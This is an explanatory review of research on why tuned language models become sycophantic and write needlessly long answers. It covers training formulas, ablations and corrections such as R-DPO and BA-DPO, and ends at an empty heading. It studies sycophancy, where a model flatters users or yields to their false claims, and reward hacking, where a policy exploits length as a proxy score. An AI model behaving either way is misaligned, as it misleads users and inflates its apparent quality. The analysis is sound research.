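# What Causes Sycophancy and Length Bias in Tuned Language Models

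## The two behaviours and the four explanations

Sycophancy and length bias are two common faults of large language models tuned to work as assistants, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Sycophancy means agreeing with, yielding to or flattering a user when the facts or sound judgment call for something else. Length bias means favouring longer answers more than their content justifies. It can appear in the people who rate answers, the models that score them, or the assistant's own output. Researchers disagree about what causes the two faults and have proposed four explanations. Human raters may reward the habits. The scoring model may judge quality by superficial signals. The assistant may have picked up the habits from the text it first learned from, or training may magnify small initial errors.

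Both faults are hard to study partly because agreement and length are so often right.

Suppose a user asks an assistant which planet has the most known moons and adds, "I think it's Jupiter." The assistant agrees, though it answers Saturn when asked without the hint. This move towards an answer in the prompt is deference. If the assistant had first said Saturn and then dropped that answer when the user objected without giving a reason, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) would count the change as a separate behaviour, capitulation.

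If the user had guessed Saturn, agreement would have been correct, so a definition of sycophancy needs more than agreement. Authors add different conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count agreement with a false stance that the prompt states or implies, and exclude mistakes that the model makes even when no stance is present. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is stricter about ruling out ignorance, and analyses a case only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, do not require a factual error. They require a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, such as an unexamined premise or a missing caveat. Their definition excludes sympathy for an upset user and a change of answer after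 the user supplies new evidence. Sycophancy is easier to measure under the narrower definitions, but they miss unearned praise for a business plan, which has no answer key.

Whether a long answer is padded depends on the question. If a user asks how long to hard-boil an egg, "about ten minutes" is enough, and four more paragraphs on altitude, freshness and ice baths are padding. The same paragraphs would suit a user who asked why their eggs keep coming out badly. *BiasReducer* (2026) separates a preference for length regardless of quality from verbosity, which it defines as unnecessary detail or repetition. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives a usable test for scoring models, which is that length should not affect the score when correctness stays fixed. Long and short answers may otherwise score differently. School arithmetic suits this test because a solution can be made longer or shorter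 without becoming wrong. Most questions people ask an assistant suit it less well, because the extra sentences usually add some information.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by governors, executive orders and calendar facts.

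Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. Developers train the model, still token by token, on example prompts with good answers, and it learns the question-and-answer format. They then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. People supplied these labels at first, but language models now supply many of them. Developers use this data to train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

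*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses an implicit score, computed from how much more probable an answer is under the tuned model than under the model it started from. The worry that one number stands in for many reasons therefore also applies to DPO.

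Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, so they need no preference labels.

The order and weight of these stages have changed a lot. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 SFT examples, then a reward model trained on comparisons over 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and a short final run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems central to R1's training and left general preferences for the last stage. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one.

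Other language models wrote much of Tülu 3's SFT data, so a new model can pick up a habit by imitating older ones before anyone collects preference labels for it.

### The score and the pull of the starting model

Two formulas recur in nearly all of the research. The first, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a pair of scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

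Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $e^z$ is also written $\exp(z)$. The fraction turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. To train a reward model, developers adjust $r$ to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible, using labels that record which answer won but not why.

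The second formula states what reinforcement learning then tries to achieve:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over prompts from $D$ and then over answers from $\pi$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones: it is the average, over answers from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets the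 price of drifting. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Shapira and colleagues define $\beta$ the other way up, so that in their paper a larger value means more pressure.)

If training could solve this problem perfectly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

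where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model, in other words, is the reference model reweighted by reward. For two particular answers $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

In a version of the moons example, the reference model agrees with the user about Jupiter 10% of the time and corrects them 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the agreeing answer one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the agreeing answer rises to about 23%. With the same reward model, it reaches 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.2$. If the correction scored one point higher instead, lowering $\beta$ would push the probability of the agreeing answer towards zero.

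### Four links and what would break them

Each explanation corresponds to part of the last equation. The ratio for the reference model reflects the effects of pretraining and SFT. The gap in scores reflects the labellers' leanings and any distortion that the reward model adds. $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly separates the ways RLHF can fail: flawed human feedback, reward models that generalise badly from correct labels, failures of the policy under an accurate reward, and biases inherited from the pretrained model.

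Annotator bias is the claim that labellers favour agreement or length. People like hearing that they are right, and a long answer looks like effort. Lambert reports that practitioners worry for this reason about letting the person who wrote a prompt also judge the answers. The claim predicts that labellers will pick the agreeing or longer of two equally good answers more than half the time. If the bias is also *necessary*, the behaviour should not grow where training uses no human labels. Replacing human labellers with a language model may not remove human preferences, because the model may have learned its own from human ratings. Verifiable rewards come closer to removing them, provided the starting model did not already have the habit.

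Reward-model compression can occur without biased labellers. Suppose raters always correctly choose the more complete answer. Complete answers tend to be longer, so length predicts the choice, and counting words is easier than judging completeness. A reward model can fit the labels by relying on length and then give a high score to padding that no rater would have liked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) generalises this in its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It proposes that training reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so quite different answers end up with the same score. Under this hypothesis, the score still reflects simple features such as verbosity and deference.

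I find the word "compression" a little too convenient here.

The reason, according to the 2026 paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is that a single score can rank the answers to a given task perfectly well. Problems arise when the score omits or misvalues something and an optimizer can exploit the error. *One Bias After Another* adds that a mere spurious correlation does not explain length bias well, because an answer's length is linked to how much information it contains. The compression explanation still makes a testable prediction, that a reward model will score a padded or more agreeable rewrite higher even where labellers show no such preference. If the model's bias never exceeds the labellers' bias, the model has only copied them, and compression explains nothing further.

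The pretraining prior is the claim that the tendency comes from pretraining text, where people often echo one another, and that tuning only brings it out. This is almost impossible to refute when stated loosely, since any fluent base model gives some probability to a sycophantic answer. A more testable version is that a user's stated view makes the matching answer more likely in the base model too. It would count against this version if the base model's answers didn't change when the prompt contained such a view. For length, the corresponding prediction is that the base model already gives substantial probability to overlong answers once a prompt puts it in a question-answering format. The reference model in the formula is poorly suited to testing either prediction, because SFT has already altered it.

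The optimization-pressure explanation has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, training magnifies a bias already in the reward, as in the moons example. The behaviour should then increase as $\beta$ falls or training continues, with the labels, reward model and starting model held fixed. If it stayed flat or fell, the weaker version would be false for that case. Shapira and colleagues hold that pressure can amplify a bias but does not create one, and they prove that the direction of change depends on how agreement and reward vary together across the base model's answers. In the stronger version, the training objective can produce the behaviour by itself. This cannot happen in the ideal solution above, because training leaves the relative odds of two answers with equal scores unchanged at any value of $\beta$. But real algorithms only approximate that solution, and a detail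 such as how a loss averages over tokens might favour long answers when the reward does not. If the stronger version is right, the behaviour should grow even when the reward does not depend on length or agreement, and that growth should change when developers alter the objective but not the reward.

All four explanations can be true together. A base model may agree slightly too often, raters may like it, the reward model may exaggerate their preference, and training may magnify the result. The explanations differ in what they predict would happen if one of these links were missing. If a base model already shows the behaviour at full strength, tuning explains little of it. Under annotator bias, the tilt enters with the labels, while under compression it enters between the labels and the scores. In the strong form of optimization pressure, the reward doesn't need a tilt. The remedies also differ,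 because cleaner labels will not fix a reward model that learns the wrong thing from clean labels, and neither cleaner labels nor a better reward model will help if the fault is in the loss. The answer for sycophancy need not match the answer for length.

### Telling a cause from a correlation

Tuned models flatter users, and raters enjoy flattery. These facts fit annotator bias, but they also fit a habit from pretraining that raters failed to punish. Shapira and colleagues complain that most evidence on RLHF and sycophancy is observational in this way, and often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction is responsible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why more preference data does not settle the matter. Many reward functions fit the same choices, and features such as length and sycophancy are correlated with one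 another and partly informative about quality, so the data alone cannot show which of them drives a score. Subtracting the part of a reward that tracks length removes the correlation but may leave its cause in place.

Experiments give better evidence because they change one thing at a time. Controlled pairs do this by changing one thing in the prompt or the answer. Yao and colleagues show a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a single added line, such as "I think the answer is B", and measure the probability of each option. They also test a line that mentions option B without endorsing it, since the mention alone might change the answer. For a reward model, the equivalent is a pair of answers that differ only in padding or in agreement. Such pairs are hard to write because adding words tends to add content or change the tone.

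Controlled pairs show that a model or a reward responds to a feature, but not how that response arose. To find that out, researchers can change the training itself in two ways. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient, such as the preference stage or the length term in a loss, and train again. In a data swap, they keep the starting model and the algorithm but replace the labels or the pairs. If the behaviour changes with the data, the data are one of its causes. Either change can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues warn that suppressing one feature in a reward may push the optimizer towards a correlated one, so a drop in length alone is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

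Where developers have released checkpoints from each training stage, researchers can compare those instead of retraining a model, which takes more compute. They run the same test on the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of the model. A jump in the results between two checkpoints shows at which stage the behaviour changed, but not which part of that stage caused it, because the data and the training objective usually change together. The test format can also create a false jump, since a base model hasn't been trained to hold a conversation.

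The remaining method examines a finished model. Researchers look for a pattern in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that accompanies yielding to the user. This shows only a correlation, so to test for causation they suppress or add the pattern while the model runs and see whether its answers change. Ideally, they also alter an unrelated pattern by the same amount as a control. A positive result identifies part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, but not whether pretraining or later tuning created it. Testing the four explanations therefore requires combining this method with checkpoints or retraining.

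## Why reinforcement learning on early reward models made answers longer

Answers grew longer in some of the earliest RLHF experiments on language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taught models to summarize Reddit posts and then tried them on news articles. On the news articles, their 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote summaries averaging 127 characters after supervised training and 175 after RLHF. On the Reddit posts, length accounted for about a third of the RLHF model's lead over the supervised one in raters' choices. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), summaries went from 132 characters after SFT to 161 after RLHF, and to 164 when a language model supplied the labels instead of people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reported a steeper rise on general instructions, from 278 characters to 637. (The paper prints the second figure as tokens, but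 its models stopped at 300 tokens, so characters must be meant.)

Most researchers treated this growth as a side effect of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that early in training, answer length changed in much the same way under every PPO variant tested, which hinted at a bias in the reward model instead. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) were the first to vary each part of the whole process separately. Their models are small and old by now, so their results describe RLHF as it was in 2023.

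### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference data whose labels come from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions (19,600 pairs). In Stack, upvotes on the Stack Exchange sites determined which of two technical answers was labelled better (100,000 pairs). In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful, so nobody had to judge them (40,000 pairs). The team trained a reward model on each set and then used PPO to tune an SFT model against it, with all models starting from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

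Rewards rose too, but the reward models scored longer answers higher, so a better score might reflect nothing except more words. To separate the two, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO inside each band:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that band from both models, and $N$ is the total. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training. If PPO moves the model from mostly short answers to mostly long ones, the average reward rises but the non-length gain stays at zero.

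The non-length gain was 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few length bands contained enough of both to compare. A second run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, gave 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack. The share on Stack may be high partly because its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens out of a permitted 256, which left little room to gain reward by writing more.

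### Rewarding length alone

The team then threw the learned reward model away and rewarded length alone:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on length, peaking when an answer reaches the target length $L$ and falling off on either side. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this reward beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on learned reward models, including a WebGPT model built from thousands of human comparisons, won 58%, 58% and 63%.

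But the judge in these comparisons, the pool of prompted OpenAI models from *AlpacaFarm*, also tended to favour longer answers. It chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time, and people did so 62% of the time, though neither figure proves a bias, since longer answers may be better. A model trained only to write more could therefore win without writing anything better. To check this, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model, without further training, and submitted the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. On RLCD the longest SFT answers won 52% of the time at 117 tokens, while the policy trained on length won 64% at 98 tokens. The judge's choices on these datasets therefore depended on more than length, and training for length must have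 changed the answers in some other way as well.

On Stack, picking the longest of eight answers won 57% of comparisons, nearly as many as either trained policy, so the judge's preference for longer answers could explain almost all of the improvement. This baseline also has a weakness on every dataset, since the longest of eight random answers may be long because it rambles.

The KL penalty seems to have raised the length-only policy's win rates. Without it, the policy wrote 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and its win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the model adds description instead. These results make a win rate of 58% poor evidence that a reward model has learned much besides length, but they don't explain why the learned rewards lengthened answers.

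### Changing one part at a time

In the main experiments, the team changed one component, retrained and measured the answers. The table shows the average answer length in tokens. "Failed" means that reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model, before PPO) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| None (standard PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 | 250 | 97 |
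| Rewards rescaled | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Length penalty added to the reward | failed | failed | 72 |
| Long outputs dropped from training | 127 | failed | failed |
| Preference data balanced by length | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Only low-confidence pairs kept | 141 | 244 | 97 |

The first four changes do not alter the preference data. Tripling the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers but did not shorten RLCD answers. Rescaling means subtracting a running average from the reward and dividing by its running standard deviation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* had tested this and found that it did little to stabilize training. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying a reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so rescaling also changes the strength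 of the KL penalty relative to the reward. On WebGPT, rescaling removed most of the extra length, and the resulting answers still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO.

The length penalty subtracted more from the reward as an answer grew. Dropping long outputs replaced any answer over a length threshold with another from the same batch, so that training never reinforced the long one. Each change stopped the reward from rising in two of the three settings. Where training worked, answers were still longer than the SFT model's and scored below those of standard PPO. The policies had apparently learned few ways to raise their scores besides writing longer answers.

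### Balancing the preference data

The longer answer won in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To remove this imbalance, Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by length difference, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. They then retrained the reward models. To measure how closely each model's scores tracked length, they had it score eight answers to the same prompt and correlated the scores with length.

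On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The simplest explanation is that this reward model had mostly learned length. Lost data is a weaker explanation, since correcting a 55.7% tilt removes only about 11% of the pairs if the tilt is similar at every step. On RLCD, accuracy held up fairly well, falling from 80% to 73%, but the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. This reward model still gave longer answers higher scores after training on pairs in which length did not predict the winner.

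This worked only on Stack, where the correlation dropped from 0.55 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, still well above chance. The tuned model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model it started from (148 tokens versus 203). The simulated judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time, even though they tend to favor longer answers.

Answers could still grow longer when the correlation was low. Another change added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a preferred answer to a different question. This cut the RLCD correlation to 0.43, the lowest of any change, but the tuned model's answers still grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO.

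The team also tracked the gap between the reward models' scores for the preferred and rejected answers over five passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. When the models were confident, they favored the longer answer, even when it was the rejected one. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training.

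The second observation adds less evidence than it seems to, because any scorer that favors long answers will be confidently right when the longer answer won and confidently wrong when it lost. A direct test also gave little support to the suspicion about easy pairs. When the team kept only the low-confidence half of the WebGPT data, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

### Data, reward model or optimizer

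On Stack, the preference data were a cause of the growth in answer length, since changing them reversed it. But the data's bias toward longer answers did not depend on human raters. It was largest in RLCD, where nobody labelled the pairs. Those pairs came from a language model asked to be helpful in one case and unhelpful in the other, and it presumably tends to write more when asked to be helpful. The model may have learned that tendency from people, but not from a rater comparing these answers.

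A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a reward model that accurately learned from data in which the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scored every longer answer 0.23 points higher would reproduce the 55.7% exactly, and it would also rank the longer answer first every time. When reinforcement learning acts on this lead, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300 with $\beta = 0.04$ and by about 7 with $\beta = 0.12$. Real runs of 150 to 200 steps may not get that far, but a slight preference in the labels, learned accurately, can in principle produce a large change in the output. Much of the WebGPT result could therefore come from the data and optimization pressure, without any distortion by the reward model.

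The RLCD result is harder to explain this way, because the correlation remained after Singhal and colleagues balanced the length of the training pairs. But they measured it on newly generated answers, where length may go together with detail or tone, so a reward model that favored detail would show the same correlation of 0.62. An earlier study by Stiennon and colleagues compares a reward model with people more directly. People edited summaries to improve them, then other people and the reward model chose between the original and the edit. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and the people each preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 66% of the time. The gap is modest, but it is in the direction that reward-model compression predicts.

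Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to reduce the reward model's length bias without changing the labels. They trained two scorers together and combined their outputs to predict each choice. One had 7 billion parameters, and the other was much smaller and received its input with random noise added, so that it could learn little except crude features such as length. Because the small model accounts for length, training pushes the large one less towards learning it, and only the large one supplies rewards during PPO. Starting from Alpaca, on prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34% and PPO with the modified reward by 14%. Human raters preferred the modified version's answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though they judged only a limited sample. Answers grew less even though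 the labels were unchanged, so the way a reward model learns from its data also matters.

Optimization strength affects how much answers grow. Shen and colleagues found an extreme case in summarization, where removing the KL penalty raised the average length from 51 to 220 and cut the win rate from 58% to 42%. But PPO did not lengthen answers under every reward in these experiments. The same PPO produced shorter answers with the balanced Stack data. It also did not lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness, where length and score correlated at about −0.3. Answers can also grow without PPO. In *AlpacaFarm*, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the SFT model raised the average length from 278 characters to 570, with no further training of that model. Length also grew when Singhal and colleagues used DPO, though its objective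 raises separate questions. These experiments did not test the effect of the pretraining prior, because every run began from an SFT model.

### Small models and adapters

To save memory, Singhal and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices called low-rank adapters. This probably made answers grow less than they would have if all the weights had been tuned. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) asked versions of the same 7B model to write biographies. The SFT model averaged 121 tokens, versions tuned with PPO through adapters averaged 171 to 218, and a version with all its weights tuned averaged 248. The fully tuned model was released with *AlpacaFarm*, so its training differed in some details.

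In those biographies, the SFT model stated 19 facts per answer and the fully tuned model stated 37, but the share that was correct fell from 39.7% to 34.5%. The extra length therefore contained about five correct facts and thirteen false ones per biography.

Some of the growth in answer length on WebGPT may have come from the token limit used in training. Singhal and colleagues capped answers at 156 tokens during PPO and at 256 during testing, and the tuned model's test answers averaged 230. Most of them must therefore have been longer than any answer the model had been rewarded for. The model may have failed to learn when to stop, since the reward model could not penalize answers that ran past the training cap.

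The small size of the reward models is the more serious limitation. The team also trained 13-billion-parameter reward models and found them only slightly more accurate, but did not report their length correlations or any PPO runs against them. A 7B reward model that is right 61.5% of the time may rely on length because it detects few other signs of quality, and a stronger model might not need to. *One Bias After Another* found that several newer reward models penalize verbosity, so newer models can't be assumed to favor longer answers as the 2023 ones did.

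Penalizing length can still do harm with a modern reward model. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170 without changing multiple-choice accuracy much. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor stated confidence.

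## Length growth that comes from the training objective

Answers can get longer during training even without a learned reward model. They did in Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, and they grow far more in some models rewarded only for correct mathematical answers. In both cases, researchers have blamed the training objective, the formula that turns preferences or rewards into changes in the model. They suspect the cause is summing over an answer's tokens in DPO and dividing by the number of tokens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

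### DPO's score adds up over tokens

DPO's implicit score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Because the score is a sum, small changes per token add up. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 on average, the sum comes to 1.0 for an answer of 100 tokens and 2.0 for one of 200. The shorter answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the longer one about 7.4 times.

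An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overrates a preferred answer that is longer than its partner and underrates one that is shorter, so the model learns more from the long ones. I don't think the sum alone establishes this. In the ideal solution, two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds whatever their lengths. DPO also gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows, so a long answer with a large lead soon has less influence. And training pushes a long rejected answer down through as many tokens as it pushes a long preferred one up. The sum could easily magnify a bias in the data toward longer or shorter answers, but it is harder to see how it would create one from balanced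 pairs.

Lu and colleagues tested their view on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated labels. They tuned the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, separately on 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. Its average score over five benchmarks was 51.0 after the first set and 40.6 after the second. Their correction, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer before summing, and it raised the average for the second set to 49.7. The sum clearly affects what a model learns from such lopsided data. On the full dataset, however, SamPO had less effect on length. Answers averaged 262 tokens before tuning, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so about 70% of the growth remained.

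*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger mismatch in length between data and output. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. A 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long. In one run, most of that growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

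To find out why, Park and colleagues compared DPO's implicit score with length. They found little or no correlation on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the score on answers the tuned model had written. They conclude that the implicit score fails outside its training data, much as a separate reward model can.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A tuned model tends to write tokens that training has made more probable, so the average log-ratio on its own answers is positive (this average is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative). The sum of the log-ratios will then tend to rise with length in any tuned model, even one whose training never favoured long answers. The correlation therefore does not explain why the answers doubled in length.

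Answer length also depends on more than how far a model has moved from its starting point. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, a variant now known as R-DPO. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalized models wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta = 0.5$, even though the penalized models had drifted further from the reference model. Their win rates on the dialogues were also higher by close to 20%, with GPT-4 as judge.

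### Averaging instead of summing

An obvious remedy is to divide by length. SimPO, a method that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A gain of 0.01 per token now adds the same amount to the score at 100 tokens as at 200. But each token in a short answer has more influence than each token in a long one, so the method has a length effect of its own. When Lu and colleagues tuned a small model on the helpful-and-harmless data, DPO gave answers of 250 tokens on average and SimPO gave answers of 15. Where the dataset preferred "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" (GPT-4 still chose the SimPO answers over the SFT model's 79% of the time.)

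Some of that collapse may come from the missing reference model. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging with the reference model kept in place, and on Tülu 2 this gave 283 tokens, against 372 for ordinary DPO. With the same data and starting model, changing the formula removed about four fifths of the growth. This is good evidence that the objective affects length, but it doesn't show whether the change removed a bias towards long answers or added one towards short answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a gentler option, which reduces the influence of only the excess portion of a long answer.

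### Correcting for length on real judgments

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. BA-DPO estimates this preference for longer answers during training and adds it to the difference in scores for pairs that meet the 1.5 threshold. The model therefore learns less from choices that the preference already explains. R-DPO's penalty enters the loss in the same place, but the penalty grows with every extra token, and developers set its strength by hand.

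The table gives average answer lengths in tokens. The gap is the implicit score's accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on pairs that don't. A gap above zero suggests that the model relies on length to predict the annotators' choices.

| Method | Length, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B | Length, 8B model | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
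| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers and 68 to the large one's. BA-DPO removed about half of that growth and most of the gap. R-DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests that it left the models favouring short answers. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share containing Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%. A length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment had a similar side effect on stated confidence. SamPO made the small model's answers even longer and had no clear effect on the large one's, so equalizing token counts does not reliably prevent length growth.

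Half of the length growth remained after BA-DPO, possibly because the method ignores pairs that fall below the threshold and because some long answers were presumably better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the votes whether length has a real benefit or every annotator just likes it, so no analysis of these labels alone could determine how many of the 96 tokens are padding.

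One comparison does suggest that the objective contributes to length growth. Annotators favoured Markdown as strongly as length, yet DPO made the small model's answers a third longer while the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%. That rise is within the uncertainty between runs. A score that sums over tokens might well magnify length more than formatting. However, the two measures are hard to compare because every answer can become slightly longer, whereas an answer either contains Markdown or does not.

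### When the shorter answer wins

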